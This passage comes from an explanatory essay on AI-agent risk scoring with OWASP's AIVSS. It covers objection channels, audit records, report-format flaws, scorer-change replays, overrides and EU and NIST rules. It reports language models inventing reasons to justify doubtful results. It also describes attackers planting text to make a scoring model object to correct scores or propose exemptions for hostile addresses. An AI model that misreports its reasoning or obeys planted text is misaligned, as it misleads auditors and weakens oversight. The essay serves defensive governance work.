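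A model that has to justify a doubtful result may invent a reason. In a third of the student cases that Van den Bulck and colleagues studied, all three main inputs were in the student's favour. The system still assigned these students to remedial classes because its threshold was a predicted chance of failing of only 10%. When explaining these assignments, two models described favourable inputs as risks. For example, they described students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past".

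A separate *objection channel* would let the model report the problem instead. Alongside the explanation, the model could fill in a short form that goes to a person:

- **Entry in question:** Persistence, which has the value 1.
- **Problem:** The trace shows that the agent keeps notes but contains no test of whether they survive the end of a session.
- **Check that would settle it:** End a session, start a new one and look for the notes.

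The form has no field for a score. The score stays at 7.1 while a reviewer examines the objection, and the published explanation can mention that a review is open. If the reviewer finds that the notes do disappear, they change the value to 0.5 and the rule engine computes a new score of 6.9 (Medium). No check on the explanation would have revealed this error, because the sound explanation repeats the disputed value.

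An attacker could also plant text to make the model object to a correct score. The reviewer therefore needs to see the original evidence as well as the model's argument, and an objection should never lift a block by itself.

Too many objections would also make the channel useless. In the large CVSS study by Jafarikhah and colleagues, GPT-5's factor values differed from the published ones about one time in five. If a model objected to every such difference, most findings would go to a reviewer. The prompt can limit objections to contradictions and gaps within the trace, such as a value without evidence or a low score from a failed scan.

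An assessor can measure the channel's sensitivity and specificity by planting errors in some traces and leaving others correct. Until someone has done so, a lack of objections should not count as approval of the score.

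## Keeping records, reviewing decisions and changing the scorer

A reviewer who follows up an objection, or an owner who disputes a score, has to find out how the score was produced. By then the assessor may have left, OWASP may have revised the formula and the provider may have withdrawn the model. An auditor can then check only what the scorer's design and the assessor's stored records allow.

### What each design has to store

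An auditor may want to reproduce a score by getting the same result from the same inputs, or to contest it by showing that an input or a rule was wrong. The factor values are enough to reproduce the e-mail agent's score of 7.1, but an auditor who contests it also needs the evidence, such as the test message and the mail that the agent forwarded.

| Design | What to store | What nobody can repeat without the model |
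|---|---|---|
| Rules throughout | Evidence, factor values, version of the rules and software | Nothing |
| Explanation-only | The same, plus the published text | Writing the explanation |
| Split scoring | The same as for rules, plus exact model version, prompt, settings and raw output | Choosing the factor values |
| Direct model scoring | Evidence, exact model version, prompt, settings and raw output | The whole judgement |

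The raw output is the model's full answer before any software extracts values from it. An auditor who has it might discover that the model answered 0.5 for Persistence but the software stored 1.

A complete record does not guarantee an identical rerun on a hosted service, because server load can change the model's answer even at temperature zero. While the model is available, the auditor can run it 20 times and see how often the original answer comes up. After the provider withdraws the model, the auditor can tell from the stored output only that the model gave that answer once. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid this problem by archiving the model file and the software used to run it.

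Losing the evidence does more damage than losing the model, because as long as the test message survives, a person or another model can apply the same definitions to it and judge it independently.

### The AIVSS report format

OWASP publishes a machine-readable format for AIVSS reports. Each report must include the system's name, the date and the assessor. For each finding, it must also include an identifier, one of ten risk categories, the CVSS vector and score, the ten factor values, the threat multiplier, the factor sum, the uplift, the mitigation factor and the final score. An auditor could recalculate the e-mail agent's 7.1 from these fields alone.

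The format has no dedicated field for the evidence or reason behind each factor value. It also has no dedicated field for the AIVSS version, although the formula changed between versions 0.5 and 0.8. Recording the version of the assessed system is optional.

Validating a report against the format checks each field separately and does no arithmetic, so it does not ensure consistent calculation, although OWASP says it does. A report whose ten factors add up to 6.5 would pass with a stated factor sum of 3.0. The format also accepts any mitigation factor from 0.67 to 1.00, not just the three values that OWASP defines. An assessor could enter 0.80 for the e-mail agent and lower its score from 7.1 (High) to 6.8 (Medium). Software that receives a report should therefore recompute the score and reject any mitigation factor that OWASP does not define.

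The format permits extra fields, so a company can fill the gaps without breaking compatibility. It could add:

- a link to each piece of evidence, with a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes
- the reason for each factor value, and who or what chose it
- the versions of AIVSS and of the scoring software
- the model version, prompt, settings and raw output, if a model took part

### From a score to a release decision

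In OWASP's guide, a committee of security, privacy, compliance and engineering staff uses the AIVSS scores and its own judgement to class each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk, so a score alone does not decide whether an agent is released. The class determines how much testing the agent needs before release, whether it needs extra safeguards and whether the decision goes to a more senior body. A governance board decides which kinds of agent the company allows and where they may run.

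OWASP gives no table for converting scores into classes and rules out averaging the findings. Two committees could therefore class the same agent differently from identical reports, and a record of the scores would not show why. The committee should write down which findings decided the class and any conditions it set. For example, a later auditor would need to know if the committee released the e-mail agent on condition that a person approves all mail to outside addresses.

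The guide also lists when to reassess an agent, such as when it gets new tools or memory, when new attack techniques appear, and at regular annual or quarterly reviews. The list does not include changes to the scorer, although these can also move a finding into another band.

### Replaying past cases before a change

A company can find out what a change to the scorer would do before it takes effect:

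1. Put together a fixed set of past cases with their original evidence and scores.
2. Score them all with the old and the new version.
3. List every case that changes band, and any release or repair decision that would change with it.
4. Have a named person study the list, then approve or reject the change and record the reason.
5. Give the new version a number and a start date, keep the old version in working order, and leave old scores labelled with the version that produced them.

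Suppose a company decides that a working demonstration of an attack is as dangerous as an attack in progress, and raises the threat multiplier for demonstrations from 0.97 to 1.00. OWASP's ten worked examples can serve as a small replay set. Seven are already Critical and stay there. The other three change as follows:

| Worked example | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual manipulation of an assistant's goals | 7.1 (High) | 7.2 (High) |
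| Missing logs across several agents | 8.3 (High) | 8.4 (High) |
| False documents in an agent's database | 8.9 (High) | 9.0 (Critical) |

The person who approves the change has one case to consider, where the exact new result is 8.95. OWASP's rule is to round halves up, which gives 9.0, but Python's built-in rounding function gives 8.9 because the computer stores 8.95 as a binary number very slightly below it. Two programs with the same formula could therefore put this finding in different bands, so the record should identify the software as well as the rules.

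The ten examples would miss some changes. All ten are scored with no mitigation, so a company could alter the value for partial mitigation without changing their scores. The AIVSS formula has few enough possible inputs to test them all. There are at most 101 base scores, 21 factor sums, three threat multipliers and three mitigation levels, which makes 19,089 combinations. Code can test all of them almost instantly and list every change of band. The past cases then show which real findings the change affects.

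Nobody can test a model update this thoroughly, because a model reads text and there is no limit to the possible texts. Anyone who replays past findings also has to separate the effect of the new version from random variation. Suppose a company using split scoring replays 300 past findings. Running the old model a second time changes the band of 9 findings, and switching to the new model changes 36, of which 30 move up, so random variation probably explains only about a quarter of the changes.

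These counts do not show which model is better, since the new model may be correcting the old one's mistakes. To find out, the company could ask experts to rate the 36 findings from the evidence, without telling them what either model chose. The approver should still expect a change of model to shift the ratings, because all five newer models in Sunkavalli's essay-marking study differed from their predecessors in average strictness.

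The size of the set matters too. If none of ten randomly chosen cases changes band, the true share of changes could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 changes band, the upper limit is about 1%.

The company has to run the comparison before the provider withdraws the old model. It should name an exact model version in its settings, because a provider may otherwise replace the model behind a general product name. If the provider offers no fixed versions, replaying a few dozen cases every week would give some warning of a change. A reworded prompt needs the same test as a new model. In an explanation-only design, a new model cannot change any finding's band, so the company only has to repeat its checks on the explanatory text.

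### Overriding a score without erasing it

Sometimes a reviewer accepts every factor value and still thinks that the score is wrong. Suppose the e-mail agent works for a law firm. The reviewer might record this override:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original score | 7.1 (High), AIVSS 0.8 |
| New score | 9.0 (Critical) |
| Reason | The mailbox holds confidential client files, and nobody can recall a forwarded message |
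| Decided by | Name of the security lead, with the date |
| Next review | When the agent's access to the mailbox changes, or after six months |

The reviewer wanted the finding in the Critical band, so they chose 9.0, the lowest score in that band, rather than calculating one with a formula. Overwriting the original 7.1 with 9.0 would leave a report whose score can't be reproduced from its inputs, and AIVSS's format check would not detect the mismatch.

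To fix a factual mistake, such as a wrong value for Persistence, the assessor corrects the value instead of overriding the score, and the formula computes the new score. If corrections are kept separate from overrides, each override marks a disagreement with the formula itself. Ten overrides that all mention irreversible actions would be a good reason to add a factor.

Overrides can also hide pressure to release a product. If nearly all of them lower the score, the formula may set scores too high, or owners may be pressuring reviewers. A second reviewer can usually tell which by checking a random sample of overrides against the evidence.

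### When new attacks have no factor

Rules become outdated as attackers find new methods. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list of risks in language-model applications treats *hidden context exposure* as a separate risk. Hidden context is material that the model receives but users are not supposed to see, such as the developer's instructions and tool descriptions. OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders can discover it and to keep passwords out of it.

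The e-mail agent's instructions might contain the password for the company calendar. None of the ten AIVSS factors covers such secrets. The CVSS base score could reflect the harm from a leak, but the uplift would be the same with or without the password. The AIVSS report format also requires one of ten fixed risk categories and has no "other" option, so an assessor has to put a new kind of weakness in an existing category. Anyone who later counted findings by category would not see the new kind emerging.

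OWASP plans to review AIVSS every year or two, or sooner if the field changes significantly. Version 0.8 took in more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5. This review schedule is reasonable for a public standard but far too slow for a company that has just found a password in an agent's instructions.

A language model can help keep the rules up to date. Suppose a model-based scanner reports the calendar password. A person confirms that the password works, has it replaced, and searches the company's other agents for the same mistake. The security team then drafts a rule that any agent with a working password in its instructions scores at least 7.0 until somebody removes the password. The team tests the rule on past cases, including harmless ones such as dummy passwords in documentation, and puts it through the usual replay and approval. Scores under the new rule carry a label such as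 "AIVSS 0.8 with local rule 1", because they are no longer directly comparable with other companies' scores.

The model should not add rules to the engine on its own, because an attacker who could plant text in the material it reads might get it to propose an exemption for a hostile address. Some weaknesses that models find, such as instructions that loosen human oversight, are also hard to express as fixed rules. For these, it is better for the team to write a precise question for the model, then version and replay that question like a rule.

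Old rules also need attention, because a rule about a product nobody uses any more can only produce false alarms. OWASP recommends keeping a repository of recurring weaknesses and the design choices that allowed them, which would help a team decide which rules to add and which to retire.

### What a full log of a model's analysis can prove

An undated product plan from Red Hat takes the opposite approach, proposing an "AI-driven" risk score for RHACS, the company's security product for software that runs in containers. The score would cover both individual flaws and whole deployments, and would include context that a basic severity rating omits. Users would get explanations based on factors and a full, structured log of the investigation, and could run the model on their own infrastructure. The plan doesn't specify whether the model would produce the score itself or supply values to a formula.

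There is a good case for this approach, because the danger of a flaw depends on its surroundings and nobody can write a rule for every combination of circumstances. A detailed log could also contain more than an AIVSS report, which records that Opacity is 0.5 but not why. Customers who host the model themselves could keep the old version for audits.

The log's value as evidence depends on who or what writes each entry. If the surrounding software records that the model opened the firewall settings at 10:02 and received a particular file, an auditor can rely on that record, check whether the file was current, and see what the model never opened. A score for the e-mail agent would be less credible if the log showed that the model had not looked at the agent's permissions.

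An entry in the model's own words, such as "I lowered the score because the mail filter is effective", is weaker evidence. It proves that the model wrote the sentence, but not that the filter influenced the score. A single run's log also cannot show whether the score is repeatable or valid.

An auditor can test a model's stated reason by running the model several times with the mail filter in the evidence and several times without it. If the scores stay the same, the filter probably did not matter. A formula needs only one recalculation for this test, while a model needs many runs and continued access to the same version, so Red Hat's option of self-hosting may be as useful to an auditor as the log.

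### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act requires records for some AI systems, but it does not require deterministic scoring. Under *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. It does not specify how a system must calculate its output or require the same input to always give the same result. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment.

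Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. That minimum would be too short for an owner who wants to compare this year's score with last year's.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Its list of technologies for which assessment bodies can seek approval includes both expert systems, which apply written rules, and generative AI, so the law allows for either approach. Under the regulation, the EU's AI Office can also order operators it supervises to explain their AI systems and preserve documents.

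Many security scorers will probably never be subject to the logging duties. Under the Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu), components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The European Commission's draft guidelines also exclude them, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, which adds that a system outside this category could still be high-risk on other grounds. The system being assessed may be high-risk even if the scorer is not. One example is an agent that screens job applicants, whose logs would be useful evidence for a security assessment.

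Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that an international and a European standard on AI logging had both advanced but were not yet final. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* lists the European draft's topics, which include how to choose which events to log and how to monitor a system after its sale, but not deterministic output.

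In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so it does not require deterministic scoring either. It encourages repeatable testing but allows quantitative, qualitative or mixed methods of measuring risk. OWASP offers AIVSS as one source of data for the framework's Measure function. A company can still require deterministic scores in its own policies or contracts, but it cannot cite the AI Act or the NIST framework as the reason.
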